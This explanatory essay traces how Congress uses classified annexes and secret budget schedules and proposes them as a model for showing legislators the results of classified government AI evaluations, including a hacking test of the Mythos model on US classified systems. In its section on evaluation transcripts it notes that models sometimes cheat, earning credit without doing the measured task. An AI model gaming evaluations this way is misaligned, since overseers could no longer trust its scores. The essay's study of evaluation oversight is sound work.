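# Classified annexes to US defence and intelligence acts as a model for legislative oversight of secret AI evaluations

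## What classified annexes and government AI evaluations are

A classified annex is a secret document that a committee of the US Congress writes to accompany a bill or the committee's report on it. It holds budget figures and instructions for programmes that the government cannot describe in public. Members of Congress may read it in a secure room. Rudesill (2016) counted at least 271 congressional reports with such documents attached since 1977 in *Classified Legislation*.

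In June 2026 the US government began moving much of its testing of advanced AI models into a classified process, under an executive order that the Congressional Research Service describes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The classified annex is a natural model to try for showing legislators the results, since Congress has four decades of practice with it. But an annex carries instructions from Congress to the agencies, while test results would have to go from the agencies to Congress.

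A case from that same month illustrates such results. US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos, a model that the AI company Anthropic was keeping from general release because of its skill at hacking, on the government's own classified computer systems. An unnamed official told the Associated Press, whose story ran as KIRO 7's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), that the model had found weaknesses within hours. The National Security Agency (NSA) and Anthropic both declined to comment. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) stressed that the agencies were probing their own defences, and nobody has alleged a real break-in. The agencies published neither the test nor the score. They could hardly have published them in full, because that would have revealed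 the weaknesses in secret networks.

The public learned of the test because Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, mentioned it at a Banking Committee hearing on 11 June. Citing General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, Warner said the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. In the unnamed official's milder account, the model found flaws within hours, which does not mean it could exploit them in that time. A legislator would need to know which account is right to decide how worried to be, but no public document shows this.

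### How a yearly bill picks up a secret document

Nearly every year Congress passes one act authorising intelligence work, another authorising defence programmes and a third providing the Pentagon's money, each with a classified annex. An agency normally needs both an authorisation act, which permits programmes and sets their terms, and an appropriations act, which provides the money.

The cycle starts when the President sends Congress a budget request for the fiscal year that begins on 1 October. In each chamber the intelligence and armed services committees draft authorisation bills, while the appropriations committees draft the spending bills. When a committee approves its draft, it usually publishes a committee report explaining the bill and how it expects agencies to carry it out. Where the explanation would give away secrets, the committee puts it in a classified annex to the report.

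Negotiators from the House and Senate then settle the differences between their versions of the bill and explain the outcome in a joint explanatory statement, which can have its own classified annex. Both chambers pass the agreed text and the President signs it. Only that text has gone through the steps the Constitution requires for making law. As Rudesill points out, the President does not sign reports or annexes. An annex therefore has legal force only where the public act contains an incorporation provision or a similar sentence pointing to it. Instructions without that backing are committee direction, which agencies are expected to follow although it is not law.

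The intelligence act for fiscal 2026 went through this process as one division of the defence authorisation act. The House and Senate intelligence committees had each written a report with a classified annex. Their negotiators then wrote a third annex, which the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* calls "the Agreement". It replaces the classified direction in both earlier annexes for every programme in the secret budget.

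Before the 1970s Congress did not use classified annexes. It passed vaguely worded public statutes, and the appropriations committees sent sealed letters explaining which secret programmes the money was for. The Church and Pike inquiries into abuses by the intelligence agencies then persuaded many observers that informal trust had failed, and annexes were part of the settlement that followed. From public references to the annexes, Rudesill infers that they contain tables of staffing and funding, explanatory discussion, and directions about particular programmes. When Rudesill wrote, Congress had not published an annex, even in redacted form, and outsiders could not tell even roughly how long one was.

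### Three documents that share a name

People in Washington use "classified annex" for three different things, and the fiscal 2026 statement happens to contain them all.

The main annex is the committees' own, the Agreement, which sets out "in detail the scope and intent of the Committees' actions". It contains the Classified Schedule of Authorizations, a table of secret budget amounts to which the public act gives the force of law. Further down, the committees order the Director of National Intelligence to send them, within 180 days, a study "with a classified annex" on what it would cost to handle secret budget work entirely on secure computers. An agency official writes that last annex for legislators, so "classified report" is a better name for it.

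The directions of travel are these:

- **Committee direction in a classified annex:** congressional committee → agency
- **Classified Schedule of Authorizations:** Congress, through a public act → agency
- **Classified report:** agency → congressional committee

AI evaluation results would have to reach Congress as a classified report. Five Democratic senators, including Warner, asked for something like this in a letter of 3 August 2026 about the government's AI testing, requesting an unclassified reply with a classified annex, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). If the administration wrote one, it would share only its name and its secrecy with the annex to a defence bill.

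Congress can use a document it sends to the agencies to demand one back. The fiscal 2026 statement contains many such demands, with deadlines of 30, 90 or 180 days, but the agencies may not comply. In the same statement, the Senate Intelligence Committee and its House counterpart complained that a working group on lessons from the war in Ukraine, which the previous year's act had required, did not exist. They also said the intelligence agencies had been "unresponsive to repeated congressional inquiries" about it. That requirement was in a public statute, so a demand for AI test results based only on committee direction would be weaker.

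### Who may read what

Officials classify information when they judge that its disclosure could damage national security. The three US levels are Confidential (damage), Secret (serious damage) and Top Secret (exceptionally grave damage). Further restrictions limit access to particular subjects within a level. To read classified material, an official needs a clearance, which the government grants after a background investigation, and a "need to know", which is a reason to see that particular item.

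Members of Congress are an exception because their election gives them access without an investigation. Their staff still need clearances, so a senator may be entitled to read a technical report on an AI model but have no aide cleared to help interpret it.

Members read the annexes, which are top secret, in secure rooms built to prevent eavesdropping. They leave their phones outside and usually leave their notes behind. The committees invite members to read the annexes, but Rudesill found that few do. Since members already have permission, a new legal right to see AI evaluations would not solve this problem.

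A company's confidential information differs from classified information. An AI developer guards its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training methods and release dates because rivals would profit from them, but their value alone doesn't make them classified. Nobody needs a clearance to read them, and the company can publish them whenever it likes, whereas only the government can declassify what it has classified. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials who receive such information in confidence to disclose it without legal authority. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold both kinds of information from the public, under separate exemptions, but doesn't authorize them to withhold anything from Congress.

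Government AI evaluations can involve both commercial and national security secrets. The main civilian tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, and their agreements with CAISI allow testing in classified settings. A single report could therefore contain both a company's launch plans and details of an intelligence agency's networks. An agency reluctant to show the report to Congress could object on grounds of commercial confidentiality as well as national security.

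(CAISI has since acquired a longer name. President Trump has campaigned to rename AI "Super Intelligence", as Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, and the unit's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, now abbreviates it to CAISSI. The page lists leading "unclassified evaluations" among its tasks.)

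### What an evaluation produces

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or of how well its safeguards work. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* divides the work into three stages. Evaluators choose an objective and a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks), run the model on it, then analyse and report the results. An evaluation produces a set of tasks, scores, transcripts and usually a judgement.

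Hacking evaluations use a wide range of tasks. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. ExploitBench, a benchmark that CAISI used on the Chinese model Kimi K3, gives the model a software flaw and measures whether it can turn the flaw into a complete working attack. The British government's AI Security Institute goes further and simulates attacks with many steps. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos had improved significantly on those simulations.

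Scores are mostly success rates with a margin of error. CAISI also combines results into a single score, on a scale where a rise of 400 points means that the odds of solving a task go up tenfold. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher has about a 91% chance. In a 21-page assessment that used this scale, CAISI judged GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, released in June 2026, to be about as capable at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released that February.

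An evaluation score is hard to interpret without knowing the test conditions. When CAISI compared Kimi K3 with American models whose weights are not public, it switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so the scores measure what those models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. Performance also depends on the prompts, the tools, the time allowed and the user's skill. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for this reason that evaluators should disclose the limits of their results along with the scores. A legislator who received only a score would have trouble telling whether an alarming result reflected the model or the test set-up.

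Transcripts are the step-by-step records of what the model did. Evaluators need them because models sometimes cheat, getting credit for a task without doing what it was meant to measure. Anyone without access to the transcripts can't check whether a score was earned this way. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes using AI tools to search for such cases, since long tasks generate more text than people can review.

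Developers then compare the results with capability thresholds they set in advance, and a model that reaches one gets extra scrutiny or stronger safeguards, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains on behalf of the large AI companies. In its classified process, the government similarly decides whether a model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model".

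Some of these outputs are more dangerous to publish than others. Transcripts are the most dangerous, because a successful one can contain a working attack that a reader could copy. Some tasks would also help an attacker, and even harmless ones lose their value once developers can train on the answers, which is a good reason to keep some benchmarks private, as CAISI does. Scores are usually safe to publish. CAISI publishes them for Chinese models, and the British institute published findings on Mythos Preview while Anthropic was still restricting access to it. Those tests used benchmarks and simulations, but a score against live classified networks also measures how weak the networks are, which is presumably why the American Mythos result stayed secret. The verdict reveals the least, although publishing the exact threshold might tempt a developer to tune a model to score just below it.

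An agency therefore rarely has grounds to withhold a whole evaluation. It could often publish the verdict and a rough score, and put the tasks and transcripts in a classified report for the committees.

### Legislators and the public

An annex makes agencies accountable to legislators, who can question officials behind closed doors, cut a budget or change the law. It does much less for the public, because voters cannot tell whether their representatives read the annex or responded sensibly to it. The public sees only the sentence in the open act showing that a secret document exists. For secrecy to be tolerable, Rudesill argues, Congress should at least announce that it is making secret law and explain the legal basis as fully as it safely can.

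The administration has so far told the public little about its AI testing. It finished a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents and reached an agreement with the government that month. The White House cyber office later declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

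Some arguments for openness concern people outside Congress, whom a classified report to a committee would not help. In a letter of 26 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) responded to reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Budd supported the NSA's involvement in testing but asked that CAISI be free to publish where possible, because outside researchers and companies use its work, for instance to avoid insecure Chinese models.

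Secrecy also limits how a legislator can use what they know. According to The Next Web, Warner cited the Mythos test in arguing that the government should require evaluation before release. Colleagues without access to the results had only Warner's word for what the test had found, and within two weeks an anonymous official was describing it differently.

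## The secret budget schedule in intelligence authorisation acts

In 1810–11 and 1812–13, Congress met behind closed doors and passed whole statutes in secret, authorising President Madison to occupy parts of Florida, which Spain then held. It kept the texts from the public for years. *Secret statutes of the United States*, a memorandum David Hunter Miller wrote for the State Department, covers these measures. Both chambers had voted on the full text of each law, and the President had signed it. Today's secret budget schedule instead gets its legal force from one sentence in a public act.

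### From hidden money to a secret schedule

For most of the Cold War, Congress needed no such sentence because appropriators hid the CIA's funds in other agencies' budget lines and explained the real purpose in their sealed letters. In 1975 Representative Edward Koch told the House that he had asked the CIA's director, Richard Helms, whether members had no right to know the intelligence budget before voting on it. Helms said they had none, and that the item was inside some larger item. Koch asked whether that might be Social Security. In the version of the exchange posted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, Helms replied that they had "not used that one yet, but that is not a bad idea".

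Until 1976 the CIA relied on a standing authorisation from 1947. The investigations of the mid-1970s ended that arrangement. The Church Committee, a Senate inquiry led by Frank Church, issued *Foreign and Military Intelligence*, the first book of its final report, on 26 April 1976. Within a month the Senate passed Resolution 400, which created a permanent intelligence committee and barred the Senate from appropriating money for the spy agencies unless it had first passed a bill authorising the spending.

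The new committee's first bill covered fiscal 1978. Its members heard about 50 hours of testimony and sent the agencies more than 500 written questions. They could publish only two small figures: $8.95 million for the staff who helped the CIA's director coordinate the other agencies, and $35.1 million for CIA pensions. For everything else, they referred to a classified report. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Authorizing Appropriations for Fiscal Year 1978 for Intelligence Activities* (1977) states that this classified report would "have the force of a Senate authorization bill" and that the agencies "shall comply fully" with it.

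The committee may have meant only that its secret figures satisfied the Senate's own rule. Resolution 400 required only a Senate-passed bill before the appropriators could act, and such a bill binds nobody outside the Senate. The House was just setting up its own intelligence committee and took no action on the bill, as Erwin (2013) recounted in *Intelligence Authorization Legislation* for the Congressional Research Service.

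A year later the Senate Intelligence Committee retreated. Its *Authorizing Appropriations for Fiscal Year 1979 for Intelligence Activities* (1978) gave the committee's classified report "the full force of any Senate report", but Senate reports have no legal force. *Authorizing Appropriations for Fiscal Year 1980 for Intelligence Activities* (1979) repeated the phrase.

By then Congress was making the claim in the act itself. In the *Intelligence and Intelligence-Related Activities Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1979* (U.S. Congress, 1978), the first of these bills to become law, Congress declared that the classified annex "shall be deemed to reflect the final action of the Congress" on authorising the money. The declaration covered the whole annex, but only so far as the annex authorised spending. But President Carter (1978), in *Intelligence and Intelligence-Related Activities Authorization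 Act for Fiscal Year 1979 Statement*, called the annex only "helpful guidance", noted that it differed from the executive's views in important respects, and promised to seek changes when Congress appropriated the money.

Congress tightened the wording the next year. Under the *Intelligence and Intelligence-Related Activities Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1980* (1979), the authorised amounts and staff numbers are "those listed in the classified Schedule of Authorizations". This gave legal force to one table instead of a whole annex. Congress still uses nearly the same sentence, but without the staff numbers.

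### Section 102, clause by clause

The secret budget schedule appears in its current form in S. 4615, the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which the Senate Intelligence Committee sent to the full chamber on 20 May 2026. Section 101 authorises money for the government's intelligence activities without naming an amount or an agency. Under section 102(a), the amounts "are those specified in the classified Schedule of Authorizations prepared to accompany this Act". If the schedule listed $200 million for a satellite programme, the law would authorise that amount just as if it appeared in the public text.

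Section 102(b)(1) gives the schedule to the President and to the appropriations committees of both chambers, which need it to write the spending bills. Under paragraph (2), the President distributes the schedule, or "appropriate portions" of it, within the executive branch, so the NSA need not see the CIA's figures.

Paragraph (3) forbids the President to publish any of the schedule, with three exceptions. The President may disclose what a 2007 law on the 9/11 Commission's recommendations requires (in practice a single yearly total), whatever is necessary to implement the budget, and anything else the law requires. The rule is unusual because Presidents generally decide for themselves what to classify and declassify, whereas here Congress would be ordering the President to keep part of a law secret.

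Section 103 authorises $568 million for the account that the Director of National Intelligence uses to manage the agencies, plus any further amounts in the secret schedule. An outside reader therefore knows the minimum authorised for the account but cannot work out the total.

The House Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) contained a section 102 worded just like the one in S. 4615. Congress then added the intelligence bill to the fiscal 2026 defence act, where the provision became section 6102. In the joint explanatory statement, the Senate and House intelligence committees wrote that section 6102 incorporates the schedule into the act and that the schedule "has the status of law".

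They made no such claim for the rest of the annex, which in their words "supplements and adds detail" to the authorised amounts. But they wrote that the executive branch "shall comply with" all the direction in the two committees' public reports. The House Intelligence Committee's *House Report 116-565* (2020) had already used stronger wording, stating that agencies "shall strictly comply" with everything in the report and its classified annex. Such wording does not give a committee report the force of law.

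The schedule limits spending only because of other statutes. *Public Law 96-450* (1980) barred agencies from spending more on a programme than the schedule allowed, unless the CIA's director or the Secretary of Defense gave the committees 15 days' notice. In 1985, Congress amended the National Security Act so that an agency may spend money on an intelligence activity only if Congress has "specifically authorized" the funds for it. According to Erwin, legislators were worried that the Reagan administration had paid for operations in Central America that Congress did not support or even know about. An agency can show it has specific authorisation by pointing to its line in the schedule.

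Congress can also waive the limit. Section 107 of the U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2003* (2002) treated any appropriation above the scheduled amount as specifically authorised, so for that year the appropriators could override the intelligence committees' ceilings just by voting more money.

### How much of the annex is law

In May 2015 Steven Aftergood, who wrote the newsletter Secrecy News for the Federation of American Scientists, argued that the annexes "appear to constitute secret law in a strict sense". He relied on the Senate committee's 1977 sentence and on instructions that the committee had since chosen to outline publicly. In the annex for fiscal 2015, for example, Congress had required the CIA, the NSA and three other agencies to submit plans for adopting a shared computer system.

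Robert Litt, then general counsel to the Director of National Intelligence, wrote in to object that each year's act incorporates only the schedule. He said the rest of the annex "has no more force than any other committee report", and that agencies would ordinarily follow it out of comity, the respect that one branch of government owes another. Aftergood published the letter and accepted the correction in the Federation of American Scientists' *ODNI: Annexes to Intelligence Bills are not "Secret Law"*.

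An executive-branch lawyer has an obvious interest in that reading, but a staff member on a congressional intelligence committee, whose interest ran the other way, agreed with Litt "as a technical point". The staff member doubted that the point mattered much, because the committees expected the executive branch to follow the annexes, it did follow them, and the committees considered them "binding in practical terms".

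Litt was right about acts worded like section 102, but Congress has sometimes gone further. The clearest case is the fiscal 2003 act. Section 108 of that act made every demand for a report to the intelligence committees, whether in the classified annex or the joint explanatory statement, "a requirement in law". An agency that ignored a demand in the annex would have been breaking a law that the public could not read. How much of an annex is law therefore depends on the incorporation provision in each year's act.

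Section 108 is a much closer precedent than section 102 for getting AI test results to legislators, because it gave legal force to demands for information, whereas the Classified Schedule of Authorizations gives legal force to amounts of money.

Outsiders seldom see the other parts of an annex. At least one fragment has become public, although Just Security, an online forum on national security law, has stated that no classified addendum to legislation has ever been declassified or leaked. The CIA's *Funding Continuity for Remote Viewing Effort* (1979), which the government released in 2004, quotes pages 66 and 67 of a House committee addendum for fiscal 1980. The committee noted that the budget had no money to continue a small project on "remote viewing", the supposed psychic ability to see distant places, and worried that the United States would no longer understand the subject well enough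 to assess Soviet work.

Under Litt's test, this was a committee's opinion with no legal force. Officials still filed it among that year's "Congressional Actions" six weeks after the President signed the act, which suggests they saw it as something to deal with. The addendum ran to at least 67 pages, which gives some idea of how long these documents can be.

### The constitutional objections

Under the Constitution, a bill becomes law only after both chambers pass the same text and present it to the President for signature or veto. The Supreme Court applied this rule strictly in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), when it struck down a provision that let one chamber overturn an executive decision by resolution. A secret table that a committee writes and neither chamber votes on separately seems to fail this requirement.

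The executive branch has made this argument about public documents too. In 2002, President Bush signed a defence act with a section that could be read as making quantities in committee documents binding on the Pentagon. The White House (2002) said it would not give the force of law to any quantity in a "table, chart, or explanatory text" in a joint explanatory statement or a committee report. It argued that doing so would violate the rule on passage and presentment.

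The schedule is easier to defend than those tables because both chambers vote on the sentence that adopts it, and the President has a copy of the schedule when signing. Statutes often adopt outside documents, such as technical standards, this way. But the defence holds only if the schedule is final when Congress votes. If committee members could revise it afterwards, a few legislators would be changing the law on their own, which the Court ruled out in *Chadha*. Congress guarded against this in the fiscal 1980 act by identifying the schedule as the one the negotiators had prepared for a particular conference report. The phrase in S. 4615, "prepared to accompany this Act", is less specific but also suggests a schedule finished before the vote.

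That defence does not apply to the rest of the annex. The committee staff member in the 2015 exchange stressed that Congress approves the annex's text and that the President receives it at signing, but giving the President a document along with a bill doesn't make it part of the bill.

The fiscal 2003 act also adopts the annex's reporting demands, and Congress did something similar in section 106 of the fiscal 2004 act. In *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, President Bush (2003) objected to "this practice of enacting secret laws" and urged Congress to use annexes, and even the schedules, in non-binding ways. That would leave less of the annex as law than Litt later accepted. But Bush did not call section 106 invalid. In the same statement, he said the executive would treat the restrictions in another section as merely advisory, on constitutional grounds, but of section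 106 he said only that the executive "continues to discourage" the practice. This reads more like a complaint about policy than a refusal to obey.

Aftergood raised a different objection, quoting a federal appeals court that in 1998 called the idea of secret laws "repugnant" because people cannot comply with laws they don't know exist. The schedule mostly avoids this unfairness because the agencies that must obey it receive their parts. His further complaint, that citizens cannot challenge a secret provision or campaign to amend it, is harder to answer.

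The Constitution also requires the government to publish "a regular Statement and Account" of all public money "from time to time", and a secret budget looks like a plain breach of this. The old practice of hiding the money in other accounts makes it worse, because the published figures for those accounts are then wrong. As late as 2013 Erwin described the CIA's funds as "hidden" in defence legislation, where Congress added them to the totals for other items. A defender of secrecy could answer that "from time to time" gives Congress some choice about when to publish, and perhaps about how much detail to give.

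The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Constitution requires the government to publish the CIA's spending. William Richardson, a taxpayer, sued to force publication, but in *United States v. Richardson* (1974) the Court ruled five to four that he could not bring the case because he had suffered no injury that other citizens had not. The majority accepted that this might leave nobody able to sue, and took it as a sign that the Constitution leaves the question to Congress and the voters.

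In June 1977 the new Senate Intelligence Committee recommended publishing the total appropriated for national foreign intelligence, but the full Senate had still not acted on the idea when the committee reported on its work from May 1977 to the end of 1978. The 2007 law finally required disclosure, and the government reported that it had appropriated $43.5 billion for the national intelligence programme in fiscal 2007. The figure for fiscal 2012 was $53.9 billion. This single annual total, which covers several large agencies, is all that section 102 in its present form expressly allows the public to see, unless another law or the running of the budget requires more.

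### Why agencies usually comply

Committee direction is not law, so a court will not enforce it. Agencies follow it anyway, most likely because the legislators who wrote it will soon review the agency's next budget request and can cut it. The fiscal 1978 report gives a small public example. The coordinating staff had asked for 196 posts, and the Senate Intelligence Committee allowed 170. The committee also cut $785,000 from the staff's budget for outside research and other contracts because it was not persuaded that the staff needed it all. In the following year's review, the committee returned to the problems it had raised.

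It is hard to say how well this works. Only the people who write annexes and those who receive them can compare an annex with what an agency then did, and both groups have reasons to say the arrangement works well. The staff member who said in 2015 that the executive branch does comply was in a position to know, but nobody outside could check the claim.

The threat also depends on Congress passing the bill. Congress enacted no intelligence authorisation act between December 2004 and October 2010. Erwin found that the appropriators met the legal requirement during those years by adding a clause of about 60 words to the defence spending acts that deemed all intelligence money "specifically authorized". The intelligence committees kept writing bills and reports full of guidance, but the agencies could spend without them. Congress passed the 2010 act just before the end of the fiscal year it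 covered, and left out the usual secret spending levels because the next fiscal year would begin before the act became law.

Even in years when Congress passes an intelligence authorisation act, other legislators can override an intelligence committee's objections. Press reports in 2004 described a secret satellite programme that the Senate Intelligence Committee had opposed. The appropriations committees and the House Intelligence Committee supported it, and it survived while its cost rose from $5 billion to nearly $9.5 billion. An agency with the appropriators' support is less constrained by the committee that writes the annex.

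The failures that outsiders can see involve public statutes, which carry more legal weight than anything in an annex outside the schedule. In one case, Congress had passed a law requiring the Director of National Intelligence to provide an unclassified report on Saudi officials' responsibility for the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. In October 2020 the House Intelligence Committee complained that the Director's office was still withholding the report, and accused the office of abusing classification for political ends. The committee wrote a penalty into its next bill that would suspend certain activities with Saudi Arabia until the report arrived. The office released an assessment in February 2021, a month after President Biden took office, so the change of administration probably did more to secure the release than the threatened penalty.

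The missing Ukraine working group is the more recent case. Section 6413 of the fiscal 2025 act made the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of Defense jointly responsible for setting it up. In the fiscal 2026 explanatory statement, the Senate and House Intelligence Committees complained that the group did not exist, but acknowledged that other executive branch projects might serve some of the same purposes. They gave the two officials 30 days from the new act to set up the group and 60 days to brief the committees on it, with no public penalty for missing either deadline. Because the new order was in an explanatory statement, it had less legal force than the statute the officials had already failed to carry out.

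## Classified annexes in the defence acts

Intelligence authorisation acts usually give the force of law to only one secret table, but for some years Congress gave it to the whole classified annex of the defence acts, including the annex's instructions and conditions. Rudesill found clauses that did this in the defence authorisation acts for fiscal 1991 to 2002 and in the defence appropriations acts for fiscal 1991 to 1995. In those years, an official who ignored an instruction in the annex was, at least in Congress's view, violating a statute.

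### Making the whole annex law

Congress began by giving legal force to the parts of a classified annex that dealt with two programmes, the SR-71 spy plane and the Milstar communications satellites. It did so in sections 136 and 165(b) of the defence authorisation act of November 1989. President George H.W. Bush signed the act but said he would treat those sections as "unenacted" and the rest as valid. In his signing statement, a document in which a President explains how the executive branch will interpret a new act, he said that the secret language had not come with the bill when Congress presented it to him, and that the Constitution requires a bill's terms to be "fixed and available at the time of presentment" (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1989).

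A year later Congress made a stronger claim, declaring in section 1409(a) of the fiscal 1991 authorisation act that the annex accompanying the negotiators' report "shall have the force and effect of law as if enacted into law". Section 8111(a) of that year's appropriations act contained the same words. Bush signed both acts on 5 November 1990. This time he based his objection on the words "as if" rather than on when the annex had arrived. He argued that Congress had admitted it had not enacted the annex and was only urging him to treat it as law. He promised to take those wishes into account, but concluded in his statement on the authorisation act (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990) that the annex's provisions "are not law". Bush (1990) repeated the argument almost word for word in his statement on the appropriations act.

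This reading is strained, because legislators write "as if enacted" to give a text an effect it would otherwise lack, and Bush's interpretation leaves the phrase "force and effect of law" with no effect. But it let him sign two large defence acts without accepting the annexes as law or calling the clauses unconstitutional.

By October 1992 Bush no longer argued that nothing in the annex was law. In *Statement on Signing the Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 1993*, Bush (1992) described that year's annex as "incorporated" in the act "by reference". He objected only to the last proviso of section 105, because it purported to limit his power to set up special access programmes, which are secret programmes that restrict who may know of them more tightly than ordinary classification does. He would have had little need to single out one proviso if he had still thought that nothing in the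 annex was law. The annex also had numbered sections with provisos, so at least part of it looked like a statute rather than a committee's notes.

Congress could meet the first two objections by sending the annex to the President with the bill and writing "incorporated" instead of "as if". No change in wording would meet the third, because Bush was claiming a constitutional power to control secret information that Congress cannot take away. He made the same claim against public reporting requirements. When the 1989 act required a report on intelligence estimates of future Soviet tank production, he said he would interpret the requirement so that it did not constrain his authority to protect sensitive information. A president would probably attach the same reservation to a statute ordering agencies to give Congress the results of secret AI tests.

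### The retreat to tables and single programmes

Congress dropped the whole-annex clause from the appropriations acts after fiscal 1995 and from the authorisation acts after fiscal 2002. It is not clear why, but a practical problem may have mattered more than presidential resistance. If a whole annex is law, so are its rough estimates and passing remarks, and an agency that needs to depart from one of them mid-year has to ask Congress for a new act. Presidential resistance fits the dates poorly, because the appropriators gave up the clause two years after George H. W. Bush left office and the armed services committees kept it for another seven years.

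Congress then settled for clauses that cover only the budget tables. In recent defence authorisation acts, section 4001 authorises the amounts in the public funding tables and applies the same rules to any classified annex accompanying the act. Section 8006 of recent appropriations acts is stronger. Where Congress has provided more for a programme than the President requested, the Pentagon must spend the money as the tables direct, including those in the classified annex, as if the tables were printed in the act.

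Congress writes a separate clause for each programme when it legislates on anything other than money. *Tracking Congress's Library of Secret Law* (Rudesill, 2017) gives two examples from fiscal 2016. Section 1677 of the authorisation act required the Pentagon to comply with classified directives about its discussions with NATO on air and missile defences in Eastern Europe. Section 8121 of the appropriations act barred spending on certain "foreign forces, irregular forces, groups, or individuals" until the Pentagon had notified Congress in the way a classified document prescribed. Rudesill infers that the second clause concerned American proxy forces.

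Section 8121 comes close to what legislators would need for AI evaluations. The public act made notification a condition of spending, and the secret document set out how the Pentagon had to notify Congress. An agency that did not notify Congress would have lost its authority to spend, a more immediate penalty than a committee's displeasure at the next budget review.

The rest of a modern defence annex is committee direction, although agencies "are expected to fully comply" with it, according to the explanatory statement for the fiscal 2016 appropriations act.

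The narrower clauses gave President George W. Bush a better argument against Congress than his father had found. Four sections of the fiscal 2004 appropriations act referred to the annex without incorporating it. Bush (2003) reasoned in *Statement on Signing the Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* that an annex which merely "accompanies" an act cannot make law, because it has not been passed by both chambers and presented to the President. He said the executive branch would treat all four references as "advisory in effect". This was firmer than his complaint that December about the intelligence act.

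A court might have disagreed with him, since both chambers had voted on the public sections that referred to the annex, as they do for the intelligence schedule. But someone would have had to bring the case, and only officials and legislators had read the annex.

### What Rudesill counted

Most of what outsiders know about the scale of this practice comes from Rudesill, a law professor who once worked in the intelligence community and on the staff of the Senate Budget Committee. For a study covering 1977 to 2015, Rudesill searched the public acts and their committee reports for sentences that refer to a classified document. A sentence in an act counted if one could reasonably read it as giving that document legal force.

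The search found 124 such provisions in 68 public laws. About half incorporated an annex in full or in part, and the others attached secret conditions to particular programmes or sums. One provision, at the height of the Iraq war, set aside $4.8 billion for classified programmes that only the annex described. The separate count of at least 271 reports includes reports with classified attachments that no statute gave legal force. Six presidents and 37 congressional majorities, drawn from both parties, had taken part in the practice.

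Congress passed such provisions at a faster rate after 2010. From the late 1970s to the mid-2000s, a typical two-year Congress passed two to four acts of this kind, containing four to seven provisions in total. For the two Congresses of 2011 to 2015, Rudesill reports seven acts and 19 provisions. Rudesill had written in 2016 that those two Congresses produced more provisions than the first eight combined. That is hard to reconcile with a combined total of 19, since eight typical Congresses would have produced at least 32. The claim would fit if 19 were the figure for each Congress, but the rate rose on either reading.

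The number of provisions fell to ten in the 2015–17 Congress, mainly because legislators had not finished two of the annual acts in time. Congress passed those acts in May 2017, with four more provisions. Even at this pace, fewer than 2% of the laws passed in a typical session create secret law.

An increase in the number of provisions that give classified annexes legal force does not necessarily mean an increase in secret law. In the 1990s, a single provision could give legal force to an entire annex. After 2002, Congress needed a separate provision for each programme it wanted to bind. Rudesill offers this change as one possible explanation for the increase, alongside growing distrust between Congress and the executive. If this explanation is right, the amount of secret law in the defence acts may have peaked in the 1990s, when the number of provisions was low.

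*The New Era of Secret Law* (Goitein 2016), a survey for the Brennan Center for Justice, also reported a sharp rise in recent Congresses. It found evidence that some of the incorporated text set substantive rules for what agencies may do, in addition to money and staffing. Those rules matter more than the totals because a secret rule can change what the government does to people, while a secret budget figure limits what an agency may spend.

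Rudesill could see only the public sentences that point to the annexes. These sentences do not show how many instructions an annex contains, how they are organised, or whether the annex refers to other secret law, such as classified presidential orders and opinions of the court that approves intelligence surveillance. They also do not show how long each instruction lasts. A spending table expires with its fiscal year, but a rule about how to run a programme might stay in force indefinitely.

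Rudesill's June 2017 update appears to be the latest published count, which leaves more than nine years of defence and intelligence acts uncounted. The clauses are public, so anyone could extend the count by reading the acts.

### The successor to Total Information Awareness

One of the four sections that George W. Bush called advisory, section 8131 of the fiscal 2004 appropriations act, concerned Total Information Awareness, the best-known surveillance project of the time. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was developing the system to search vast collections of records, including those of private companies, for signs of terrorist plots. The project caused a public outcry over privacy, and Congress used section 8131 to cut off its funding.

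In the same section, Congress authorised a replacement programme of data tools for counter-terrorism and foreign intelligence. The section exempted this programme from the ban and identified it only by reference to the classified annex. The public text allowed agencies to use the tools only in lawful military operations abroad, or in lawful foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens.

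A careful reader could therefore learn from the act's public text, without a leak, that the project had a successor and whom the government might use it against. This was better than no disclosure. But critics had objected to what Total Information Awareness did with people's records. Congress had ended that controversial project publicly but kept the description of its replacement secret, so a reader could not find out whether the new programme did the same things.

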